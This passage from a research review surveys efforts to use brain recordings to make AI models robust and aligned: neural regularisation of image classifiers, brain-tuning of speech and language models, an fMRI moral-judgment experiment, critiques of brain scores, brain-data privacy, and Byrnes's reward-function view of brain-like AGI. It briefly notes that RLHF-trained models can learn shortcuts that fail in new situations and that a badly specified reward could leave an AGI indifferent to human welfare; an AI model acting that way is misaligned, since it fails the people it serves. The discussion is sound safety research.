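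With the predictions, the classifier got about 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under the heaviest random noise, against about 20% for an ordinary network. The roadmap lists this work under "attack type" with a gain of 22.5%, but that figure is for random noise, which is not designed to fool the network. The gain against real attacks was much smaller. The median L∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, compared with 0.029 for adversarial training. Training on a shuffled version of the brain data, which no longer showed which photographs looked alike to a mouse, raised it to 0.0030, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the mouse's brain had represented. Li and colleagues had not designed the method to resist attacks, however, and they point out that adversarial training does much worse against types of change it was not trained on.

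Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, tried a more direct version. Their network had to classify photographs and also predict, from one of its middle layers, how macaque V1 neurons would respond to them. Its combined loss was

*L* = *L*<sub>class</sub>/σ<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> + *L*<sub>neural</sub>/(2σ<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>) + log σ<sub>c</sub> + log σ<sub>n</sub>

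Here the network learns the balance between the two tasks by adjusting σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>n</sub>. The logarithms stop it from ignoring both tasks by making both values very large. As in Li and colleagues' work, a model's predictions replaced the raw recordings.

They tested the network on corrupted images rather than attacks. It did better than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 kinds of corruption, mostly noise, blur and digital damage, but no better on the weather effects. Shuffled brain data gave no benefit this time, which is better evidence that the content of the recordings mattered. The researchers also considered whether the network had simply learned to ignore fine detail, which engineers could achieve without brain recordings. They reconstructed images from the network's activity and compared them with the original noisy images, filtered to contain the same amounts of coarse and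 fine detail. The reconstructions had sharper edges and less background noise, so filtering could not fully explain the difference.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) moved from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. V1 neurons respond to edges and stripes, while IT neurons respond to complex things such as faces or hands. Training the network to match IT activity made it more robust and its behaviour more like people's. According to the roadmap, accuracy under attack rose by 13.3 to 20.9 points on images like those the monkeys had seen, and by 9.6 to 11.1 points on a different set of photographs. These attacks were also tiny, with L∞ limits of 0.001 and 0.002, so they changed each value by at most about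 half a brightness step.

The table compares the four experiments.

| Study | Recordings | Images shown to the animals | Network | Test | Gain over an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons at a time | 5,100 | ResNet-18 | Random noise; white-box attacks | About 20% to 50% correct; smallest fooling change from 0.0025 to 0.0034 |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | Macaque V1, from published measurements | None for the front end (450 to score networks) | ResNet-50 | White-box attacks | 16.4% to 51.1% correct |
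| Safarani and colleagues, 2021 | Macaque V1, 458 neurons | 24,075 | VGG-19 | 14 kinds of corruption | Better on 9 of 14 |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2023 | Macaque IT, 188 neurons | 2,880 | CORnet-S | White-box attacks | 9.6 to 20.9 points |

All of these figures come from convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, and the gains may not carry over to newer designs.

### Replacing the brain with a robust teacher

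Most studies of this kind compare a network trained on brain data with one that has no defence. That is a weak baseline, because an engineer worried about attacks would already be using adversarial training. To be useful in practice, brain data would have to beat that method or add something to it.

Mineault and colleagues explored this in a simulation where an artificial network, called the teacher, stands in for the brain. They made the teacher robust by adversarial training on MNIST-1D, a very simple artificial dataset that can supply as many examples as needed. They then trained a second network, the student, in several ways. In one, the student learned only the teacher's labels. In another, it also had to match the similarities between the teacher's internal responses to different examples, much as Li and colleagues' classifier had to match those between the mouse's neural responses.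 The student was given the teacher's responses to clean examples only.

With the smallest training set, the students had the following accuracy under attack:

| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal responses | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |
| Adversarial training and the teacher's internal responses | Up to about 1 point more than adversarial training alone |

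The 17-point gain shows that a robust system's responses to clean examples can carry information about how it resists attacks. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the student has to copy the teacher's strategy as well as its answers, though they know of no established theory of why this works. The extra point beyond adversarial training is small but might be worth having, since they estimate that getting it from scale alone could take about twice the computation.

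A real brain would probably be a worse teacher than the simulated one, which was certainly robust to the attack in question because the researchers had trained it to be. They could also read all of its activity without error. The simulation therefore shows that a student can learn robustness from a robust teacher, but not that a mouse or monkey brain has the right kind of robustness to teach.

To test the effect of errors in the recordings, Mineault and colleagues also repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the teacher's activity. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared. Two pictures may produce similar responses on one occasion and different ones on another, and a student that matches a single recording learns this random variation along with the real similarities. Noise helps VOneNet because it is added inside the network while the correct label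 stays the same, so the network learns to ignore it. In neural regularisation, the noise is part of the target that the network is trained to reproduce.

Researchers can reduce this noise by showing each picture many times, but then they have time for fewer pictures. If they have enough recordings to build a good digital twin, a network that imitates a brain area, they can instead train on its predictions, as Li and colleagues did.

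### How robust brains are

All of this work assumes that the visual cortex resists adversarial changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested that assumption by attacking a monkey's neurons. For each recording site *i* in IT, they wanted to know the largest change in response that a small change to the image could cause:

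*s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, ε) = max<sub>‖δ‖ < ε</sub> | *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x* + δ) |

Here *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the site's response to image *x*, and ε limits the L2 norm. They divided the result by how much the site's response normally varied across images, which let them compare neurons with artificial units.

Since nobody can read the weights of a monkey's brain, the researchers built an artificial model of 21 recording sites and attacked the model with small changes to images. They showed the altered images to the monkey, used its responses to improve the model, and repeated this over six days. By the end, the smallest changes they tested, with an L2 norm of 1, affected the neurons 2.7 times as much as on the second day. By this measure, such a change is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white. People asked whether an image had been changed this way were right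 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

As the researchers had expected, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks, and this second gap may be larger than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model while those on the networks used the actual weights. On average, a change slightly over 2.5 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. With a change of 10, sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their favourite category.

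Guo and colleagues offered two explanations for how such sensitive neurons could support such reliable vision. Either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors somewhere, perhaps by combining signals from many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, thought the experiment valuable but saw no paradox, because robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. If, as they assumed, the altered images had not fooled the monkey, IT must represent an object's category across many neurons and not in a few specialised ones.

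This reply defends primate vision, but it makes neural regularisation harder to justify. If robustness depends on how a whole population of neurons works together, a recording of 188 or 458 of them may miss it. Lonnqvist and colleagues warn that there is little guarantee that small recordings will capture such a code. If the brain corrects errors after IT, even a complete recording of IT would not show how it does so.

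Evidence about perception itself has to come from behaviour. Guo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which adversarial images misled people who saw them only briefly, and a 2020 experiment that attacked the vision of monkeys. The changes to the images had L2 norms of about 49 in the first and 21 to 43 in the second, far larger than those used against classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues have shown that when the norm is above about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting a different object into the picture, so these results do not reveal a hidden weakness in human or monkey vision.

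Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler changes also affect people. But influencing perception is a much smaller effect than causing a confident mistake, such as calling an elephant a clock.

Other researchers asked whether people can guess what a machine will call an adversarial image, which tests whether people and machines share features rather than whether people misclassify the image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people often could, even for images that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and answers the experimenters chose. People seemed to be making educated guesses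 from superficial clues such as colour, and agreement dropped almost to chance with better controls.

People probably do resist the tiny changes that defeat an undefended classifier. But researchers attack artificial networks with full knowledge of the network, and they have never been able to attack a person with full knowledge of that person's brain. Human vision may look more robust partly because it has faced weaker attacks.

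### Recent evidence

The results above date from 2019 to 2024, and more recent work gives only modest support to the idea that brain data make networks robust. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used human EEG and found small but consistent improvements.

When the roadmap appeared in 2024, its authors knew of no one who had simply trained a network to imitate brain activity on a large scale and then attacked it. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a conference abstract, describes something close to this, using models trained to predict activity in the higher visual areas of the human brain. The models predicted responses to new images well, but image changes of 3/255, invisible to people, often altered their predictions dramatically. The models differed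 much more in sensitivity to attacks than in accuracy. As with the two versions of VOneNet, a good match to the brain on clean images did not guarantee robustness.

Researchers have also asked the reverse question of whether making a network robust makes it more like a brain. It seems to in V1, where *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks predicted responses better than ordinary ones did. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two later visual areas, macaque V4 and IT, and found no such improvement. The robust networks had become less like ordinary networks, but no more like the monkey. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes a similar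 position on how people sort objects into categories. If a network can become robust without becoming brain-like, copying the brain is at most one route to robustness. Engineers who want a network to see categories as people do may also need other data, such as people's judgments of which images look alike.

Some researchers hope to gain more by using recordings from several visual areas at once. *Monkey upload* takes this approach with macaques, on the grounds that V1 neurons respond to simple edges and are therefore very sensitive to slight changes in an image. Later areas should be less sensitive, though the experiment on IT suggests that individual neurons there are also quite sensitive.

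Mineault and colleagues see only a narrow path from brain data directly to more robust networks. They hope instead that understanding how the brain forms robust representations will inspire new methods. To that end, they recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, since neural regularisation has relied on responses to clean ones. Guo and colleagues have shown that such recordings are possible in IT, although refining the attacks on 21 sites took six sessions of about five hours each. Similar recordings from several areas at once could show whether, and at what stage, the effect of an attack fades as signals pass through the visual system.

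## Training and scoring language models against brain recordings

Researchers have also trained speech and language models on brain recordings, hoping to make the models more robust, as with image classifiers, and to improve specification. Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's answers. The ratings show which answers people prefer but not how they reached their judgments, so a model can learn to produce the preferred answers by a shortcut that fails when the situation changes.

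One remedy is process supervision, in which developers reward the right steps as well as the right result. It has improved models' mathematical reasoning, but someone has to write or check the steps, and people often cannot explain how they did something. Mineault and colleagues suggest also using brain activity, since it reflects a decision while the person is still making it. They expect it to be most useful for judgments that are hard to label, such as moral ones, and for skills that people cannot put into words, such as avoiding a car accident. It might also reveal states that do not match a person's behaviour, such as malice or an intention to deceive.

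The simplest approach is to train a model so that its internal activity matches the brain activity of people hearing or reading the same words. A more ambitious approach would have a language model predict brain activity as a hidden step, then base its text on that prediction. A program that plays a board game could similarly focus on the moves a player seemed to be considering, based on the player's brain activity.

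### Brain-tuning

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, took the simplest approach. Brain-tuning is their name for the further training of an existing model on recordings of human brain activity. They used fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling podcast, for a total of 6.4 hours. They tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had learned to fill in missing pieces of audio, while Whisper had learned from audio paired with text. For each model and each listener, they did the following:

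1. They cut the audio into overlapping 16-second windows, matched these to the scanner's rate of one image every two seconds, and allowed for the slow response of blood flow.
2. They discarded the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) that responded too inconsistently when the person heard the same story again. This left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person.
3. They added a layer that averages the model's output over time and predicts the response of every remaining voxel.
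4. They adjusted this layer and most of the model to reduce the squared error of the predictions, and stopped when the error on two stories kept out of training no longer fell.

To see whether a model had become more brain-like, the researchers calculated its brain score, which measures how well its internal activity predicts new brain recordings. In the brain areas that process meaning, the scores of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT rose by about 30%. Whisper's score did not rise significantly, and no model improved in the areas that first process sound.

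Moussa and colleagues also wanted to know how much of each score came from the sound of speech rather than its meaning. They removed from the model's activity everything they could predict from simple features such as speech sounds, then calculated how far the score fell:

*R* = 100 × (*B*<sub>original</sub> − *B*<sub>remaining</sub>) / *B*<sub>original</sub>

A large *R* means the match depended mostly on sound. Brain-tuning lowered *R* for all three models, including Whisper, in the areas that process meaning.

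The tuned models also did better on ordinary speech tasks, such as recognising words and telling one type of sentence from another. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Training on brain recordings from the wrong parts of the stories did not help, and neither did further training on the audio alone. The correctly matched recordings therefore contributed to the gains, even though they were less than 0.7% of the size of the original training data.

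As another control, Moussa and colleagues tuned the speech models to match the internal activity of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Performance improved on two tasks, the same two that gained most from brain-tuning. This suggests that brain-tuning added information about meaning that the speech models had largely lacked. A model trained on vast amounts of text already has much of this information, so it may gain less from brain-tuning. None of the tasks in the study tested safety.

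### Making a model less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did the reverse and asked what a text model loses when it becomes less like a brain. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all small by current standards. The fMRI recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

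They gave each model two tasks, with the combined loss

*L* = 0.1 *L*<sub>language</sub> + 10 *L*<sub>brain</sub>

The first term trains the model to predict text as usual. The second trains an added layer to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, but reverses the sign of the training signal before it reaches the model. As the added layer gets better at finding information about the brain, the model changes to remove that information. For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies of the models the same way, but with the brain images in the wrong order. These copies stayed about as good at predicting brain activity, so any difference between the two groups should come from the loss of information about the brain.

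Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 sets of questions about language, covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other areas. As a group, the less brain-like models did significantly worse than the comparison models, although both were about equally good at predicting text. Results varied by model. BERT trained on the *Harry Potter* recordings did worse in every area, while GPT-2's decline on the same recordings just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and its results on the other recordings were inconsistent. Models tuned to be more brain-like beat the comparison models in every setting, but they did not always beat the original models, which had received no extra training.

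The experiment shows that some of the information that predicts brain activity is useful for language. This is not very surprising, since a reader's brain responds to the meaning of words, and a model without information about meaning would do badly on questions about it. The experiment does not show that a capable model must process language the way a brain does. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-like models will be safer but did not test it.

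### A test on moral judgments

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most closely related to AI safety. Six researchers supported by AI Safety Camp, a research programme, trained language models on brain activity recorded during moral judgments and found no benefit.

The recordings came from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues. People in an fMRI scanner read short scenarios in which someone did something moral, immoral or neutral, and rated the act from 1 to 4. Some violations were intentional and others accidental. Karpov and colleagues used a version of the data that reduces each brain image to 1,024 regions. They added one layer to each model to predict the activity of these regions, and another to answer questions from ETHICS, a standard set of problems about everyday morality. They then trained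 the models on the questions, the brain data or both, in different orders.

They also tried several ways of sampling the brain activity, such as averaging it over a scenario or taking it from the end of each sentence. Activity near the end of the scenario tended to work best. In all, they ran 450 rounds of training. The table compares training on ETHICS alone with training on ETHICS and brain data. Accuracy is the average over several runs.

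| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 58.3% | 57.0% | Not given | Not given |
| BERT-large | 333 million | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

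Adding brain data slightly raised the average accuracy of two models and lowered that of the other two. Accuracy varied far more than this between runs of the same model, with some runs no better than guessing and others above 90%. DeBERTa's apparent drop of 11 points comes from comparing three runs without brain data to nine with it.

Training also did not make the models significantly more brain-like. DeBERTa's brain score rose by 0.002, against a standard deviation of almost 0.1, and it fell to 0.237 when the model was trained on the brain data first and ETHICS second. The brain areas linked to moral reasoning and to understanding other minds did no better than the visual areas, which Karpov and colleagues had chosen as a control because they expected no improvement there.

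Mineault and colleagues think the cause may have been too little data. Karpov and colleagues likewise call for more recordings of moral reasoning and for better training methods. The models were also small, and their results varied so much from run to run that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The recordings may also be part of the problem. Someone who reads a scenario in a scanner is also processing words, picturing the scene and preparing to press a button, so the judgment may account for only a small part of what fMRI picks up.

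Even a positive result would have been limited evidence of safety, because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and a model can know this without acting on it.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* gives some reason to keep studying social reasoning. The study used a language model to propose what distinguished the brain responses that language models predicted badly. Two themes stood out: social and emotional intelligence, and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT-2 XL on ordinary text datasets about those themes improved its match to the brain, so narrowing the gap that brain recordings had helped to find did not require training on brain data.

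### Bits per second

Brain data are expensive, so they are worth collecting only if they provide something that people could not provide more cheaply by talking, typing or clicking. Mineault and colleagues compare these sources by how many bits of information they carry per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in a wide range of languages, while many kinds of overt behaviour carry no more than about 10, by another estimate.

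For brain recordings, they collected the rates at which researchers had decoded what a person was seeing or trying to communicate:

| Recording method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
| Implanted electrodes | Movements of a cursor | 8.00 |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Images | 3.24 |
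| EEG, with flickering symbols | Spelling | 16.86 |
| EEG, without them | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow | Intended movements | 0.087 |
| fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light through the skull | A choice among three options | 0.078 |

Implants can thus reach 10 bits per second, and fMRI comes within roughly a factor of two of that. The highest figure is less relevant because the person chooses a symbol by looking at it, and the EEG picks up the rhythm of the symbol's flicker, which reveals little about the person's reasoning. The best implant carried a third as much information as ordinary speech, which carries about 500 times as much as fNIRS.

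The comparison is even worse for fMRI when price is included, because it needs a special room, trained staff and coolant for its magnets. Mineault and colleagues therefore consider implants, electrodes on the surface of the brain and functional ultrasound better candidates for large-scale use. The ultrasound figure came from a very small volume of brain, and scanning a much larger volume might raise it considerably. A thin film of surface electrodes had reached 45 bits per second, but nobody had yet tried it in people.

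These rates mostly measure how fast a decoder recovers something the person could have said or typed, so they do not settle the matter. The best reason to record a brain is to learn something the person cannot or will not report, and that might be worth paying for even if the information comes slowly. Mineault and colleagues think brain data could be better than asking people if behaviour does not reveal the information at all, or if brain data cost less per bit. The second condition seems far off.

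People can also provide more than labels. Training vision models on people's judgments of which images are most alike made the models more robust and better at learning from a few examples. In another experiment, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. A model trained to attend to those parts became harder to fool and a better match for neurons in the monkey visual cortex. Training on brain data would have to work better than these methods, and better than adversarial training for image classifiers, to justify its cost.

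Mineault and colleagues recommend that researchers who collect brain data record a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each, because the signals are noisy. The Courtois NeuroMod project has scanned people while they watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 50 hours, and early results suggest that training on these scans improves audio models. For safety, Mineault and colleagues would rather record people playing games that involve cooperation, bluffing or ethical choices, such as Diplomacy, Hanabi and poker. As of 2024, they knew of no one who had trained a model on such recordings.

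### Proposals for larger models, and privacy

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for adding brain data to the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Donoso distinguishes everything a person's brain does over time from what a scanner records of it and from the person's visible actions, which include text and speech. A model also trained on scanner recordings could learn from brain activity that never shows in the person's actions.

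Because recordings are scarce, Donoso would save them for the most valuable steps of training. He proposes reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), a counterpart to RLHF, and chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), a counterpart to training on written reasoning. RLHB is more relevant to safety, since Donoso thinks ratings capture only part of how people value things. The proposal is theoretical and untested. Much of the information that *B*\* contains and *A* lacks could be noise or facts about the person's body, and the moral-judgment experiment shows how hard it can be to extract anything useful.

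It also raises a privacy problem. Brain data are most valuable for training when they reveal what people do not say, which may also be what people most want to keep private. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for brain foundation models, a related kind of AI that learns general patterns of brain activity from large collections of EEG and fMRI recordings. Developers can then adapt such a model to many purposes, including training other AI systems.

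Some of the recordings come from hospitals and universities, which collected them under strict rules, sometimes decades ago. Others come from consumer devices such as headbands that track sleep. Developers often combine the two, and patients who agreed to an epilepsy study could not have foreseen every later use. New models can also find new information in old recordings. One of them, BrainWave, learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five examples.

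Hanley and colleagues group the problems under privacy, consent, bias, the sharing of benefits, and governance. They doubt that ownership is the right basis for protecting brain data, although arguments about the text used to train language models are often about copyright. They would put more weight on dignity, responsible stewardship and collective decisions about use. Brain recordings of malice or deceit, which some proposals suggest collecting, would be even more sensitive.

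### What a brain score measures

Most of these experiments use brain scores to judge whether a model has become more like a brain. Researchers usually calculate one as follows:

1. They give the model the same words that people heard or read in the scanner, and save the model's internal activity.
2. On part of the data, they fit a linear formula that predicts each voxel's response from that activity.
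3. They use the formula to predict the rest of the recordings and compare the predictions with the real responses.

Moussa and colleagues then averaged the results over all the voxels *V* in a brain area:

*B* = (1/|*V*|) Σ<sub>*v*</sub> ρ<sub>*v*</sub> / *NC<sub>v</sub>*

Here ρ<sub>*v*</sub> is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses of voxel *v*. *NC<sub>v</sub>* is the voxel's noise ceiling, an estimate of how much of the response any model could predict given the noise in the recordings.

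In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three datasets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which was trained to predict the next word, scored highest and explained all of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also works by predicting what comes next.

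A model can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's objective. Antonello and Huth found in 2024 that models trained to translate predict brain activity about as well as models trained to predict the next word. Both tasks may force a model to learn many features of language, some of which the brain also uses. Brain scores therefore provide limited evidence about the brain's own goals, which some researchers try to identify by inferring its reward functions.

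Mineault and colleagues report that the brain scores of vision models have reached a plateau. Perhaps newer models are no more brain-like than older ones, or perhaps the score cannot distinguish between them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found evidence of the second problem in a similar method for comparing models with human behaviour. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of several pictures was the odd one out, had each model generate artificial judgments, and tested whether the method could identify the model that had produced each set. It succeeded less than 80% of the time, even though the correct model was always among the candidates. *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds that the ranking of vision models by their match to the brain depends on the measure used.

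### Simple explanations for high scores

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets used by Schrimpf and colleagues and found a flaw in the original study, which had randomly assigned moments in the recordings to fitting or testing. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so two neighbouring sentences tend to produce similar responses whatever they mean. If one sentence is used for fitting and the next for testing, a formula can score well using only the fact that they are neighbours.

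To show how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that contains no information about language and represents only which moments are close together. With the random division, it predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did on the main dataset, in which people read short passages. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one part of that dataset and 63% in the other. When the researchers kept whole passages together, as many other studies do, this approach no longer worked.

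Even with the better division, simple features explained most of GPT2-XL's success. The table shows how much of the variation that GPT2-XL predicted was also predictable from each set of features.

| Features | First part of the dataset | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus fixed representations of each word | 81% | 90% |
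| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

A fixed representation assigns a word the same numbers in every sentence, so it cannot reflect how the words combine. GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the total variation in the recordings. An untrained model with random weights also scored above chance, but sentence length and position accounted for almost all of its score.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 44 models. With passages kept whole, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores disappeared unless they included models with fixed word representations, which did poorly on both. Position, the rate at which words appear and, for the passages, fixed word representations accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the brain recordings on all three datasets.

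These findings also affect how to interpret the experiments that change a model's brain score. When Merlin and Toneva removed what predicts brain activity, they may mostly have removed information about individual words, and that alone would hurt performance on many language tests. Moussa and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they tested the tuned models on separate speech tasks and showed that tuning on mismatched recordings did not help.

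### The defenders' reply and stricter tests

*Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist's web page, contains a long response to an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper. The reviewer agrees that the random division was a mistake but worries that readers will dismiss the whole field because of it. Many research groups had always tested on separate stretches of a story or on whole new stories, and many had controlled for word rate. The three datasets were also small and unusual. Each had five to ten people, and two used isolated sentences or short passages. An fMRI study of about 100 people had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The reviewer adds that the analysis covered only a narrow set of language areas, while models also predict activity well in other parts of the brain.

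Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published paper. They checked 28 studies that used other datasets and found that only one had divided its data at random. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and note that larger studies with natural stories often do find the link. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, adds that the match between models and brains holds under other measures of similarity and appears only for models trained on human language.

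*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter test with four requirements. A model had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. It had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between different brain recordings. Removing a particular kind of information from the model had to worsen its predictions where one would expect. Finally, the model's match to a brain recording had to come reasonably close to the match between one brain recording and another. No model met any of these requirements in 146 comparisons on three datasets.

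Jia checked whether brain activity itself could pass the test. In one dataset, activity from one session met the second requirement when used as a model of another session. In a different dataset, one person's brain activity failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure on that dataset is weak evidence about whether it resembles a brain. Jia also notes that few independent recordings were complete enough for the full analysis, and does not conclude that language models can never match brains.

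Researchers also lack an agreed standard for what would count as a real match between a language model and the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts language with vision, where researchers can compare a network's layers with a known sequence of brain areas. Neuroscientists do not understand the stages of language processing well enough to make that comparison, and they disagree on the boundaries of classic language regions such as Broca's area.

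## Copying the brain's reward system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, would copy part of what makes people want things, rather than copy what a brain represents by training on recordings of it. He expects someone to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, on the same principles as the human brain. Such a machine would learn from rewards, so its programmers would have to write a reward function, the rule that scores how good or bad an outcome is. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which introduces the latest edition of his 15-part series, Byrnes warns that the wrong rule would make an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody knows how to write the right one. He hopes to find part of the answer in the innate drives that lead people to care about one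 another.

### Dopamine and reward prediction error

Neuroscientists have a good account of how a brain might learn from rewards. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine, while monkeys received drops of juice. At first the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

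This pattern closely resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward received now, *V*(*s*) is the future reward the learner expects in situation *s*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. When the light comes on, a trained monkey's expectation jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. If the juice then arrives as expected, the error is 0. If no juice comes, the error is −1. The learner uses these errors to correct its expectations and to favour actions that turned out better than expected.

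The formula does not explain where *r* comes from. Some circuit in the brain has to make juice rewarding for a thirsty monkey, and something must also make praise or a friend's relief rewarding. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network design and learning rules but have neglected the signals that should drive learning. He suspects the brain has a great many of these signals. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the fly's centre for learning associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the tutor's song, or further from it, than before, so the bird's reward depends on a comparison made inside its own brain.

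### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Byrnes's learning subsystem consists of the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second part of his series, explains that such a part is useless to the animal until it has learned something during the animal's life. The genome can still specify how the part learns, how fast, and how its areas connect. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, at the back, adds about 10%. His earlier estimate was 96%, but in 2024 he excluded the thalamus and the pallidum because they also do other things.

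The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that the genome specifies. Some of these work without learning. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run. Other reflexes and drives send rewards and error signals to the learning subsystem. According to *Two subsystems*, the next part of the series, these signals are the main reason a squirrel learns to bury nuts while a person learns to seek status, even though the cortex may learn in much the same way in both.

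Several kinds of evidence fit this division. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and that researchers have often attributed the brainstem's work to it. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection to them. The equivalent structure in fruit flies is wired differently even in genetically identical flies. If the mixing is random, later stages must learn to use the result. Marblestone adds that Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put specialised instincts there, though counting cell types does not show what the cells do.

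Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold instead that the cortex contains evolved modules for particular tasks. One of Byrnes's readers objected more specifically that neurons in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles in animals that have never seen because their eyelids were closed. Edges have been present for as long as eyes have, so evolution would have favored a cortex that was partly prepared to detect them before any visual experience.

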